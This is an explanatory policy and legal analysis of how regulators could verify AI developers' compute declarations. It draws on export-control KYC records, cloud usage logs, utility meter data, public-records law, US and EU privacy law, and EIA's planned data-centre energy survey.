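Export controls created another source of records. According to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*, from October 2024 BIS could approve an overseas data centre as a "Data Center Validated End User" after reviewing its security. Suppliers could then send it advanced chips without applying for individual licences. Avellar and Grunewald note that, in return, the data centre had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. The logs were valuable because they recorded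 how many chips were still in the building, whereas BIS's other records only cover how many chips suppliers shipped to a buyer over time.

The January 2025 revision, part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, divided the validated-end-user programme in two. Some companies could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. To check that share, BIS would have needed an inventory for each country. The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and removed the validated-end-user authorisation for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The inventory and reporting duties ended with that authorisation.

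The rule that replaced them took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies to rented computing. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide more than a set amount of computing to covered companies. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres that share work count as one.

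The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the values it processes, so an H100 scores the same at 8 bits as at 16. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers customers far too small to train a leading model quickly.

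The limit applies to capacity rather than the amount of computing done, so a cloud company's allocation records can show directly whether a customer had access to more than 750 H100s, with no need to estimate utilisation. Ownership is harder to establish, because the rule also covers customers that reach the chips through an intermediary. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media use to choose what to show people. Allocation records can't establish whether a customer qualifies for that exemption, so the provider also needs evidence of what the chips were doing.

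Under the rule, BIS expects a chip supplier to obtain and keep records of the data centre's KYC checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. National Law Review describes a refusal as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Either way, a server builder may soon hold a copy of information that only the cloud company used to have. Katten also tells companies that own or finance data centres abroad to review their customers' ownership, so some landlords may start to keep such records too.

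Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. None of these requirements produces a record of how much computing an American developer used in the United States.

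The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. BIS had long advised that renting out computing was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS now says its rules have barred these rentals to Chinese companies since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If a court disagreed, the new KYC duties could be struck down along with the licence requirement.

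The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not done so by mid-November (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills, the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts, to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). If the Remote Access Security Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

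NDTV Profit reports that Nvidia has set its own limit and will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. To apply that limit, Nvidia has to learn something about its customers' customers, information that normally stays with the cloud company.

### Privacy, cost and moving abroad

Critics of cloud reporting worry first about privacy. Heim and colleagues reply that the customers affected are a few large companies, and that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. Providers would not read code or data, and could report only when they had reason to suspect a violation. This is a good answer for allocation and billing records but a weaker one for chip activity, because detailed readings could expose how a developer trains its models. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this information might also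 reveal details of customers' data.

Cloud companies and data-centre landlords can confirm training more easily than inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a training customer is usually a large, identifiable company with a long job, whereas inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software. Monitoring each request would directly affect users' privacy. A verifier who only wants to know how much capacity was serving a model could ask for chip-hours instead.

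Foreign customers also have reason to worry that a government could use an AI reporting scheme to spy on them. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report on a customer based in an allied country to that country's government, which would then share agreed information with the US government. They also point to "confidential computing", in which a protected area of the chip lets a customer prove one fact about a job and keep the rest secret. In 2024 nobody had fully tested it for this purpose.

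Heim and colleagues argue that compliance costs would be limited because providers already collect most of the data and few customers would exceed the threshold. They concede that compliance could still burden smaller cloud companies and strengthen the largest ones. Their argument is weaker for the November 2026 rule, because its limit of 750 H100s is about a fiftieth of what a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would need, and a data centre has to investigate a customer's ownership before it knows whether the limit applies. Crowell & Moring warned that the Remote Access Security Act could disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies had built over nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing was not an export.

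The best-supported objection is that business will move abroad. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* attributes much of the demand to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. Heim and colleagues accept that one country acting alone would push customers and risky projects elsewhere. They propose selling advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar oversight, and the November rule applies part of that idea by attaching conditions to American chips wherever they go.

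That approach works only while other countries want American chips enough to accept the conditions. The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion column, argues that friendly countries will build alternatives if they think Washington can cut them off through broad, discretionary rules. At least one destination, Malaysia, is moving towards more disclosure. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

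## When may a record holder hand over a customer's data?

Privacy rules, secrecy laws and contracts limit what utilities, landlords and cloud companies can give a verifier, even when they want to help. A verifier can get past those limits in four ways. The customer can consent. A state can make disclosure a condition of connecting the site. An agency with the legal power to do so can compel the record holder to answer. If a public body holds the record, anyone can request it under public-records law.

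### Customer consent and audit clauses

Consent is the simplest route at a declared site. The operator signs an authorisation specifying the meters, dates and recipient, and the utility sends the readings. Many American utilities already offer this through Green Button Connect, a standard system that sends meter data directly to a company the customer has chosen. A verifier should insist on direct delivery, because an operator could edit the data before passing it on.

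State rules often require the customer's consent by default. California law, for example, bars electricity and gas companies from sharing a customer's consumption data with third parties unless the customer agrees. It makes an exception where another law or an order from the state's utility commission requires or permits the disclosure. An AI regulator that persuaded the commission to issue such an order would not need the data-centre operator's consent.

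Consent permits disclosure only if it comes from the record holder's own customer. In a leased hall, the utility's customer is usually the landlord, whose tenant may be a cloud company that rents servers to the developer. The developer can consent to the release of its own usage logs, but releasing the hall's power readings requires the cloud company's consent, and releasing the utility bill requires the landlord's. The bill may also cover other tenants who have nothing to do with the declaration.

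An operator could also consent selectively, for example by authorising the release of readings from only the smaller of its two meters, or withdraw its consent if it disliked where an inquiry was heading. A regulator can reduce both risks by requiring consent before the site opens, for every meter at the address and for a fixed number of years.

A customer can consent to disclosure in advance through an audit clause in its contract. Cloud contracts and leases may let the customer's auditors inspect records of the customer's own use, but a regulator can do so only if the clause names the regulator too. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts for critical computing services to give both the bank and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit at the supplier. A similar clause in contracts for AI training would let a verifier ask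 a cloud company for records of a developer's chip-hours without negotiating each release.

### Totals and infrastructure secrets

Without consent, a utility can usually publish totals only for groups of customers large enough to hide each member. California and Colorado have used versions of a "15/15 rule", under which a group must contain at least 15 customers and none may account for more than 15% of the total. If a data centre draws 100 MW on average, the utility can include it only in a total of at least 667 MW, and a verifier could not pick it out. In a rural county where the data centre uses most of the power, the utility would have to withhold the county's figure.

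Federal law separately protects critical energy infrastructure information (CEII), detailed engineering or vulnerability information about the energy system that could help someone plan an attack. Once FERC, the federal energy regulator, designates a document as CEII, neither federal nor state public-records laws can force its release. A substation diagram could qualify, and so could a study of which equipment failures would cut power to a data centre. A site's general location does not qualify, and a monthly electricity total is unlikely to, so an operator would have a weak case for citing CEII to keep its bill secret.

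FERC can give CEII to people who show a need for it and sign a non-disclosure agreement. A verifier could therefore use a substation diagram to count a site's connections, but could not publish the diagram.

### Disclosure as a condition of connection

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in May 2025, requires large customers to disclose information in return for a grid connection. It covers new or expanded connections on the ERCOT grid where the load at a single site would exceed 75 MW, a threshold the state's utility commission can lower. The table lists the required disclosures.

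| What the customer discloses | Who receives it | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it has a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could change, delay or replace this one | The utility, which may share it only with the commission and ERCOT | The customer may withhold or anonymise competitively sensitive details |
| On-site backup generators | The utility, which must tell ERCOT | The law has no separate clause for this item |
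| Proof that it owns, leases or otherwise controls the site | The utility; ERCOT can ask to see it | Customer-specific information that ERCOT obtains this way is exempt from public-records requests |

ERCOT can ask for any other information the utility has collected if it needs it to check compliance with the planning standards. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* explains that the same exemption from the state's Public Information Act then applies. The public therefore sees almost none of it. When a data centre connects to an existing power plant, the commission has to post its decision online with the competitively sensitive parts removed.

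The law is designed for grid planning, so it leaves gaps for anyone checking AI declarations. It does not require a site to report what its computers are for or how much electricity it used last year. Sites must report backup generators only if the generators can't export power to the grid and can together supply at least half of the site's demand, so a 200 MW campus with 90 MW of generators would not have to report them under that clause. The 75 MW threshold is also high by AI standards. A site just below it could run about 75,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in four days at 40% utilisation.

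An AI regulator is not among the recipients either, so the Texas utility may not give it the information on duplicate requests, even if that information is relevant to a company's declared plans. The regulator would have to ask the customer directly or persuade the legislature to add it to the list.

Permits can carry similar conditions. In *Oversight*, the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for tighter control of the industry, recommends that local governments approve a data centre only if it publishes its electricity use every month. The operator would also have to report whether it had exceeded the capacity in its "will-serve letter", the utility's commitment to supply the site. The institute criticises Phoenix, Arizona, for requiring these letters without any way to check compliance once the data centre is running.

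Compute Law Blog's *Energy and water use reporting for AI data centers* reports that Virginia's legislature passed a measure in 2026 requiring water utilities themselves to report the total volume they supply to data centres each month. This creates an outside record without anyone's consent, but a single total from a utility that serves several data centres would not show how much any one of them uses.

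Export controls also make supply conditional on information when they tie chip sales to a data centre's know-your-customer records.

### Compelling a utility or landlord

When the operator refuses, a government verifier needs a legal power to demand the records. In the United States, the main constitutional limit on such demands is the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches but gives customers little protection for ordinary business records held by a supplier. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer could not reasonably expect privacy in his cheques and deposit slips because he had voluntarily given the bank the information in them. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a telephone subscriber had dialled. If this "third-party doctrine" covers electricity records, a data-centre operator has no constitutional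 objection when an agency gets the operator's meter readings from the utility.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the doctrine to electricity records in *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012). The Drug Enforcement Administration had issued an administrative subpoena, a written demand that needs no judge's approval in advance, for more than 14 months of power records from three homes in Alaska. It wanted the records because growing cannabis indoors takes a lot of electricity. The utility refused, citing its policy of keeping members' records confidential.

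The court upheld the demand. It described the records as the utility's own, and no more private than those in *Miller*. An agency needed only authority from Congress, proper procedure and a specific request for records relevant to its investigation, even if it had no evidence of a crime. Records could also be relevant because they might clear someone of suspicion. This would suit a verifier, who usually wants to find out whether a declaration is accurate.

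The ruling favours data-centre operators on two points. The court accepted that a promise of confidentiality might sometimes justify resisting a subpoena, but found that this utility had shown no such agreement with its customers. Data-centre operators often have such agreements with their utilities. The court also distinguished this request from an earlier subpoena for records of unnamed people in a labour camp. It had quashed that subpoena because the statute did not authorise demands about groups. An agency that asked a utility for the records of every customer above 50 MW could face the same objection unless Congress had clearly authorised such requests.

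The U.S. Supreme Court has since narrowed the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it ruled that investigators conducted a search when they obtained a week of a suspect's phone-location records from a mobile company. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to two hours of location data held by Google. In both cases, the Court reasoned that location data reveals far more about a person's life than bank records do and that, unlike bank records, it is not shared voluntarily in any normal sense, because people can hardly avoid carrying a phone.

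A data centre's electricity bill does not fit either description well. It shows how a business operates, not where anyone sleeps or which doctor they visit. An operator negotiates its power supply, sometimes over several years, and may choose to build its own plant. *Miller* therefore looks like the closer precedent, though none of these cases involved a data centre. In *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026), Paul, Weiss expects more litigation over requests that make a company search all its records for customers who match a description. A request to identify every customer with the load pattern of AI training would be of that kind.

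The ruling that protects meter data most strongly is about homes. In the Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), residents challenged the Illinois city's public utility for reading their meters every 15 minutes and storing the data for up to three years. The court held that this was a search, because appliances have recognisable patterns of power use and the readings could show when people were at home, asleep or eating. It also doubted that people accept constant monitoring just by having electricity.

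The *Naperville* court nevertheless found the search reasonable. Utility staff rather than the police collected the data, the purpose was to modernise the grid, and the city had promised not to give the data to outsiders without a warrant or court order. The court warned that it might decide differently if the utility took readings more often or the police could get the data more easily.

This reasoning applies less clearly to a company's meters, because the court started from the special protection of the home, which a data centre lacks. A company could still point out that readings frequent enough to show the pattern of AI training reveal what is happening inside the building, as the residents' readings did. The operator's constitutional argument is weak for 15-minute billing data and untested for several readings a second, so a verifier that wanted the more frequent readings would be safer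 with a statute that expressly allowed it.

A business that receives a demand for its records also has rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on request. SCOTUSblog explains that, unless there is consent or an emergency, the business must first have a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker, without risking a penalty for refusing. The Court recognised a looser standard for a few closely regulated trades, such as selling alcohol and dealing in firearms, but it did not list data centres or utilities among them.

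The utility, not its customer, has the right to contest a demand for meter data. A utility with nothing to lose may comply, while one that fears losing a large account may contest the demand for months. Fast grid recorders may overwrite their data within weeks, so a verifier needs the power to make the record holder preserve the data during the dispute.

All these cases concern limits on a power the agency already had. The drug agency, for example, issued its subpoena under a statute. Congress has given no agency a general power to check AI companies' compute declarations, so a domestic verifier would have to rely on an existing power, such as the Commerce Department's authority to subpoena records about exports, or wait for a new law.

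### Cloud records and the Stored Communications Act

Cloud companies are also subject to the federal Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public. The Act distinguishes the content that customers store or process from records about the customers. A developer's code, training data and model weights would normally count as content, while how many chips it rented and for how long would count as customer records.

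| Type of information | May the provider volunteer it to a private auditor? | May it volunteer it to a US agency? | What can an agency use to compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, such as code, training data and model weights | Generally only with the customer's consent | Generally only with consent or in an emergency | A warrant, in practice |
| Usage logs and other detailed account records | Yes, unless its contract forbids this | Generally only with consent or in an emergency | The customer's consent, a warrant, or a court order in a criminal investigation |
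| Basic details, such as name, address, length and type of service, and source of payment | Yes, unless its contract forbids this | Generally only with consent or in an emergency | A subpoena |

As written, the Act lets agencies obtain some stored content with less than a warrant, but large providers have insisted on a warrant since 2010, when an appeals court ruled that emails deserve that protection. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court strengthened the providers' position by comparing location records to the emails, documents and photographs that people keep on a company's servers and regard as their own.

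The middle row of the table is the hardest for a regulator. Usage logs are the best evidence of how much computing a customer did, and a cloud company could show them to a private auditor. But it could not voluntarily give them to a US agency, and the agency could compel them only with a warrant or in a criminal investigation. A civil inquiry into a declaration's accuracy would not qualify. With a subpoena, the regulator could learn who the customer was, the type of service and when it began, but probably not how many chip-hours the customer used each day.

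A cloud provider may hand over a customer's data if the customer consents, so a law that required developers to declare their computing could also require them to authorise their providers to confirm it. Alternatively, Congress could write an exception into the Act. The Act already lets an agency order a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while the agency seeks a warrant or court order.

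The restriction on voluntary disclosure to government covers only American federal, state and local bodies. An international inspectorate would therefore count as an outside party, and a provider could give it account records but not content.

### Public-records requests and trade secrets

Public-records laws apply to documents that government bodies hold. A journalist or researcher can use these laws to see a city utility's water bills or a permit file, but not the files of a privately owned power company, unless a regulator has copies. Most of them exempt trade secrets and confidential business information.

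The federal exemption became much broader in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the government how much each shop received in food stamps. The trial court ordered disclosure because it read the exemption as covering only information whose release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. LexBlog's *Supreme Court Weighs In on Protecting Trade Secrets and Confidential Information* (2019) explains that the Supreme Court rejected that test. Information is now confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. According to Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the shops met both conditions because they did not publish sales by store and the government had long promised to keep those figures private.

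If a data-centre operator keeps its monthly power use private and gives the figure to a federal agency under a promise of secrecy, outsiders are now unlikely to get it through a freedom-of-information request. The agency can still use it. *Argus Leader* therefore helps a government verifier make companies a credible promise of secrecy, but makes it harder for independent researchers to repeat the check. An operator that publishes its site-level consumption would struggle to claim later that the same figure was confidential.

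States have their own exemptions, and overcoming one can take a lot of work, as with a request to a city for an Oregon data centre's water use.

### The Dalles

The city of The Dalles supplies water to Google's data centres on the Columbia River. On 24 September 2021 Mike Rogoway, a reporter at *The Oregonian*, asked the city how much water it had delivered in 2020 to Design LLC, the name on Google's accounts. The city refused the same day, according to LexBlog, and called the figure a trade secret.

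*The Oregonian* appealed to the county's district attorney, who reviews such refusals in Oregon. The district attorney found that the city had not shown the figure to be a trade secret and ordered its release. On 29 October the city sued the reporter and the newspaper to keep the figure secret (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *City of The Dalles v. Rogoway*). The Reporters Committee represented the newspaper. The mayor said Google was worried about competitors learning how it cooled its servers (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon’s city of The Dalles*). *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* (Rogoway, 2022) reports that Google paid more than $100,000 towards the city's case.

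Google then changed its mind about secrecy, and the city settled in December 2022. Under the Wasco County Circuit Court's *Stipulated General Judgment of Dismissal* (2022), the city would release a single yearly total for all the meters on Design LLC's accounts from 2012 to 2021, and provide later years on request. It would also pay $53,173 in legal costs, which Google covered. The city kept the right to argue that individual meter readings were trade secrets.

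The city's records showed that Google used 355.1 million gallons in 2021, or 29% of all the water used in The Dalles. It used 279.8 million gallons in 2020 and 233.3 million in 2019, according to *We Now Know How Much Water Google’s Oregon Data Centers Use* (Moss, 2022). Google attributed the growth to its newest data centre there.

Google had published its own figures for the site a few weeks earlier, so outsiders could compare the company's statement with its supplier's record. The Tampa Free Press reports that Google said it withdrew 358.3 million gallons in 2021, 0.9% more than the city's total. Google also reported discharging 83.8 million gallons, which left net consumption of 274.5 million. A verifier who compared the city's meter readings with net consumption would have found a false discrepancy of 29%. The match with withdrawals is good evidence that Google's figure was accurate,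 although Google knew by then that the city was about to release its own figure, and Google may have used the same meters as the city.

After the settlement, Google told the Associated Press that it would no longer claim site-level water use as a trade secret at any of its US data centres. This weakens the argument that an annual total reveals a company's cooling design. The question remains open for hourly readings and for electricity, and because the parties settled, no court ruled on the trade-secret claim.

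Public-records requests can also be too slow for quick verification. In this case, the newspaper waited almost 15 months for an annual total, even with free legal help.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Developers often ask local governments and utilities to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) before discussing a site. The agreements may cover the company's name, its plans, and its expected use of power and water. Developers want to stop landowners from raising prices and to keep planned locations from competitors. Companies also argue that rivals could infer a data centre's design from its water use.

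Some NDAs stay in force long after the site opens. According to the American Water Works Association, as cited by Compute Law Blog, NDAs prevent utilities in several states from releasing data on data centres' water use. In Georgia, a television station that made a public-records request received documents with the water figures blacked out.

A public body generally can't exempt itself from a public-records law by signing a contract, so a court could order it to release a record despite an NDA. But a small city may prefer to honour the agreement and let the requester sue. NDAs restrict privately owned utilities and landlords more, because no public-records law applies to them. The *Golden Valley* ruling suggests that a written promise of confidentiality could help a utility resist a subpoena. But many contracts allow disclosures that the law requires, so a verifier should check for such a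 clause before assuming that an NDA blocks its request.

In 2026, legislators began trying to restrict non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) between data-centre developers and public bodies. Georgia's Senate Bill 421 would bar local governments from signing NDAs that hide a data centre's energy and water use. Compute Law Blog listed it as pending in May. In April, Representative McIver introduced a federal bill that would restrict such NDAs and treat violations as unfair or deceptive trade practices. It would also make developers disclose a site's location and expected electricity and water use at least 180 days before taking any definitive step to develop it. The federal bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

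Both bills deal mainly with agreements between developers and public bodies, and mostly wouldn't cover contracts with private landlords and cloud companies. The AI Now Institute wants the federal government to ban NDAs in proceedings that involve utilities and grid operators, which hold the most useful electricity records. If there is no ban, it would deny companies that use NDAs any preferential power rates or access to connection queues.

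Disclosure laws can also protect companies in ways that prevent verification. When New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, vetoed a bill requiring data centres to report energy and water use, he recommended anonymising the data to protect proprietary information. Anonymised figures can inform energy policy, but a verifier can't compare them with a named site's declaration.

### Business data in the European Union

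The General Data Protection Regulation protects people, not companies, so it is less of an obstacle to sharing business meter data than household data. The EU's 2019 electricity directive lets customers see their consumption data and have it sent to another eligible party, and a 2023 regulation sets common procedures for giving and withdrawing permission. An operator in the EU could therefore authorise a verifier to receive its readings if the verifier is eligible under national rules.

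Without the customer's permission, the verifier needs a legal power to get the records. The AI Act lets the AI Office request documentation from the provider of a model, but does not appear to give it an express power to demand records from the provider's utility or landlord. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets public bodies request data from companies in cases of "exceptional need". As adopted, the term covers emergencies and some tasks that the law assigns to a public body, if the body has no other way to get the data in time. Routine checks on AI declarations would be hard to justify on these grounds. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting these requests to emergencies.

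Trade secrecy is a weaker defence against an authority that has the legal power to demand the data. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets protects information that is secret, is valuable because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. A data centre's detailed load data could meet all three conditions. But the directive leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose information to public authorities, and the AI Act obliges those who receive such information to keep it confidential. A company can therefore insist on safeguards but can't refuse a lawful request just because the data is commercially sensitive.

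The public has a stronger claim to information on emissions into the environment, which EU law does not let authorities withhold on grounds of commercial confidentiality. A researcher could use this rule to ask for the emissions of a data centre's gas turbines, and might be able to estimate from them how much the turbines ran.

### How to share the data

Permission to share data is of little use if the record and the declaration cover different things. The verifier first has to match meters to the site. The account may be in an unfamiliar name, as Google's was in The Dalles, and one campus may have several meters. The utility should draw up the list of meters from its own maps and connection agreements, because an operator that wanted to hide a meter would leave it out. The list should show what each meter serves, since a meter may cover a neighbouring building or record power that another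 meter has already counted.

The records also have to cover the same dates as the declaration. Suppose an operator truthfully declares that a site used 7,200 MWh in a training run from 10 March to 8 April, drawing 10 MW, and drew 2 MW at other times. The utility bill for 20 February to 21 March would show 3,744 MWh, and the bill for 22 March to 20 April would show 4,896 MWh. Neither is close to the declared figure, and their sum, 8,640 MWh, is 20% too high. With hourly readings, the verifier could add up exactly the 30 days of the run, after checking that the operator and the utility used the same time zone.

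The utility should encrypt the data and send it directly to the verifier, with a digital signature that would reveal any later change. The agreement should limit who can open the file, what they can use it for and how long they can keep it. These limits matter to operators because detailed readings could show a competitor when a new cluster started up or how heavily the operator uses its chips.

Often the verifier can ask the utility a yes-or-no question instead of requesting the readings. To check a declaration of 7,200 MWh, it could ask whether the site's total for the agreed dates was between 6,800 and 7,600 MWh. A "yes" would support the declaration without revealing the exact total or the daily pattern. For a small site, it may be enough to ask whether the total was below about 2,800 MWh, the minimum energy for a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 16-bit precision.

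Repeated yes-or-no questions could reveal the total almost exactly, because each answer can halve the possible range. Ten more questions would narrow an 800 MWh range to less than 1 MWh. The parties can prevent this by agreeing on a fixed set of bands in advance and having the utility state which one contains the total. The verifier then doesn't have to tell the utility what the operator declared, and a utility that wanted to please a large customer would not know from the question which answer to give.

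The utility should still keep the original readings in case the answer contradicts the declaration. It can give the verifier a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a reading. If a dispute reaches court, the utility can produce the full record and the verifier can check that it is the one used for the original answer.

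## Can regulators use the data-centre figures that governments collect?

When an AI regulator can't get a site's meter readings from the utility, another government agency may already have asked the operator how much energy the site uses. The European Union collects such figures every year, and the United States plans to start in 2027. But most of these figures are reported by the operators themselves, and the law may stop agencies from sharing them.

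An energy agency's figures for a data centre, unlike a utility's bill, originally come from the operator. If they match what the operator declared to an AI regulator, this shows only that the operator was consistent. A mismatch is more informative, because an operator that reported 300,000 MWh to the energy agency and 200,000 MWh to the AI regulator for the same site and year would have to explain the difference.

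### From cryptocurrency miners to Form EIA-872

In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, is responsible for collecting data-centre figures. In 2024 it used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose data centres also use a lot of power. Reuters reports that two mining companies sued, claiming the survey was rushed and invasive, and that EIA halted it. To settle the case, EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had already received and to invite public comment before trying again.

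The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, cited in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, already gave the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) a general power to require data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". The emergency procedure had let EIA skip the usual comment period, which made the survey easier to challenge.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) was more cautious with AI, launching three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026, in Texas, in Washington state, and in northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies that ran data centres in those areas and planned to ask each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, servers and cooling.

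In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 9 April, EIA (2026) explained that the pilots had to be voluntary because of the type of federal approval they used. The pilots would also cover on-site power generation and PUE, but each respondent would get only some of the questions. A second round would cover at least three more states. The agency expected to finish both rounds by 30 September and "currently" planned to develop a mandatory survey after that. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, presented this plan as a commitment already secured.

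EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. The agency expects 1,400 respondents to spend about nine hours a year each on the form. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

According to Voltgrid News, the official notice of the proposal does not list the questions or state whether companies must file. The April letter and the 1974 Act both suggest that EIA can and will require answers, but the form still needs a control number from the White House budget office. Until the form has one, the Paperwork Reduction Act bars the government from penalising anyone who ignores it.

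The proposed US survey of data-centre electricity use would cover facilities above 1 MW, which is low enough for checking AI declarations. A 1 MW site could run about 1,000 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would take more than nine months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The survey would therefore cover almost any single site where a developer might train a model above that threshold. Campuses whose buildings share power and cooling would also count, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the proposal.

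The timing is less useful to a verifier. The 2027 survey would collect data for 2026, so a developer that trained a model in January 2026 would not have to report the energy used until at least a year later. If the form asks only for annual totals, the figure would also combine the energy used for that run with the rest of the site's energy use in 2026.

### What the confidentiality law allows

EIA intends to publish the results only in aggregate, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 (CIPSEA). When an agency collects information for exclusively statistical purposes and promises to keep it confidential, the Act lets the agency use the answers only for statistics. An official who wilfully discloses an identifiable answer without authority can go to prison for up to five years.

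The Act rules out using these figures to check a company's declaration. Its definition of a "nonstatistical purpose" includes any administrative, regulatory or law-enforcement use that affects a particular respondent. It also includes releases under the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist could not get the company's answers that way either.

| What an AI regulator might want | Does CIPSEA allow it? |
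|---|---|
| Published national or regional totals | Yes |
| One site's answer, to check a declaration | Only if the respondent gives informed consent and the head of the agency approves |
| Confidential answers from many sites, for statistical research | Possibly, after a successful application, but only for statistical use |
| A copy of the form from the operator itself | The Act does not restrict what operators do with their own copies |

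Consent could work for an operator that wants to cooperate. If a law forced every operator to consent, a court might doubt that the consent was real, so requiring operators to give the regulator a copy of the form would be simpler. The regulator would then have only the operator's word that the copy matched the original, unless the operator also let EIA confirm it. Even an exact copy would contain only what the operator had reported to EIA.

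Through the research route, people can apply for confidential data to develop evidence, using a single website shared by federal statistical agencies. EIA has set out how it would collect security information from successful applicants. An AI regulator's statisticians might use this route to find out how heavily data centres of different sizes use their capacity, and choose better assumptions for their own estimates. But if a company's answer looked suspicious, they could not pass its name to colleagues in enforcement.

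Published totals could reveal under-reporting across the whole industry. If developers declared far less energy use for AI than the survey found, some of them would probably be leaving work out. But this comparison would work only if the form separated AI from other computing, which EIA may not ask for. Regional totals would be less useful where one company runs most of the data centres, because EIA would have to withhold any figure that revealed a single respondent's answer.

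Keeping the answers secret makes sense because companies are more likely to answer a statistical survey honestly if nobody can use their answers against them. If an AI regulator could see the answers, an operator that planned to mislead the regulator would have a reason to give EIA the same false figure. Secrecy therefore makes the national totals more accurate, but it prevents the regulator from finding companies that gave two agencies different answers.

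Some advocates of mandatory reporting accept anonymised publication. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* proposes that operators report the energy used by computing, cooling and other equipment separately, and that a third party anonymise the data before publication. The group argues that utilities can see a facility's total load but not what drives it. The breakdown would help grid planners forecast demand in a heatwave. It would also give an AI regulator better averages, but the regulator could not use them to check a named site's declaration.

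### Surveys of utilities and power plants

EIA treats electricity producers and sellers differently. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* describes ten surveys of the power industry, including annual and monthly forms and one daily form. The agency publishes many answers by company or power plant. In its standard notice for surveys outside CIPSEA, EIA also warns respondents that the 1974 Act requires it to give company-specific data to other federal agencies that request it for official use, including regulation and law enforcement.

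A federal AI regulator's access to one site's answers to Form EIA-872 depends on what EIA promises when it collects them. If EIA promises confidentiality under CIPSEA, the regulator would need the operator's consent. Without that promise, the regulator could request the answers for official use. The comment period is the time to argue for collecting the answers without the promise, because EIA could not fairly withdraw it after companies had answered. A state regulator or a treaty body might need a separate legal basis in either case.

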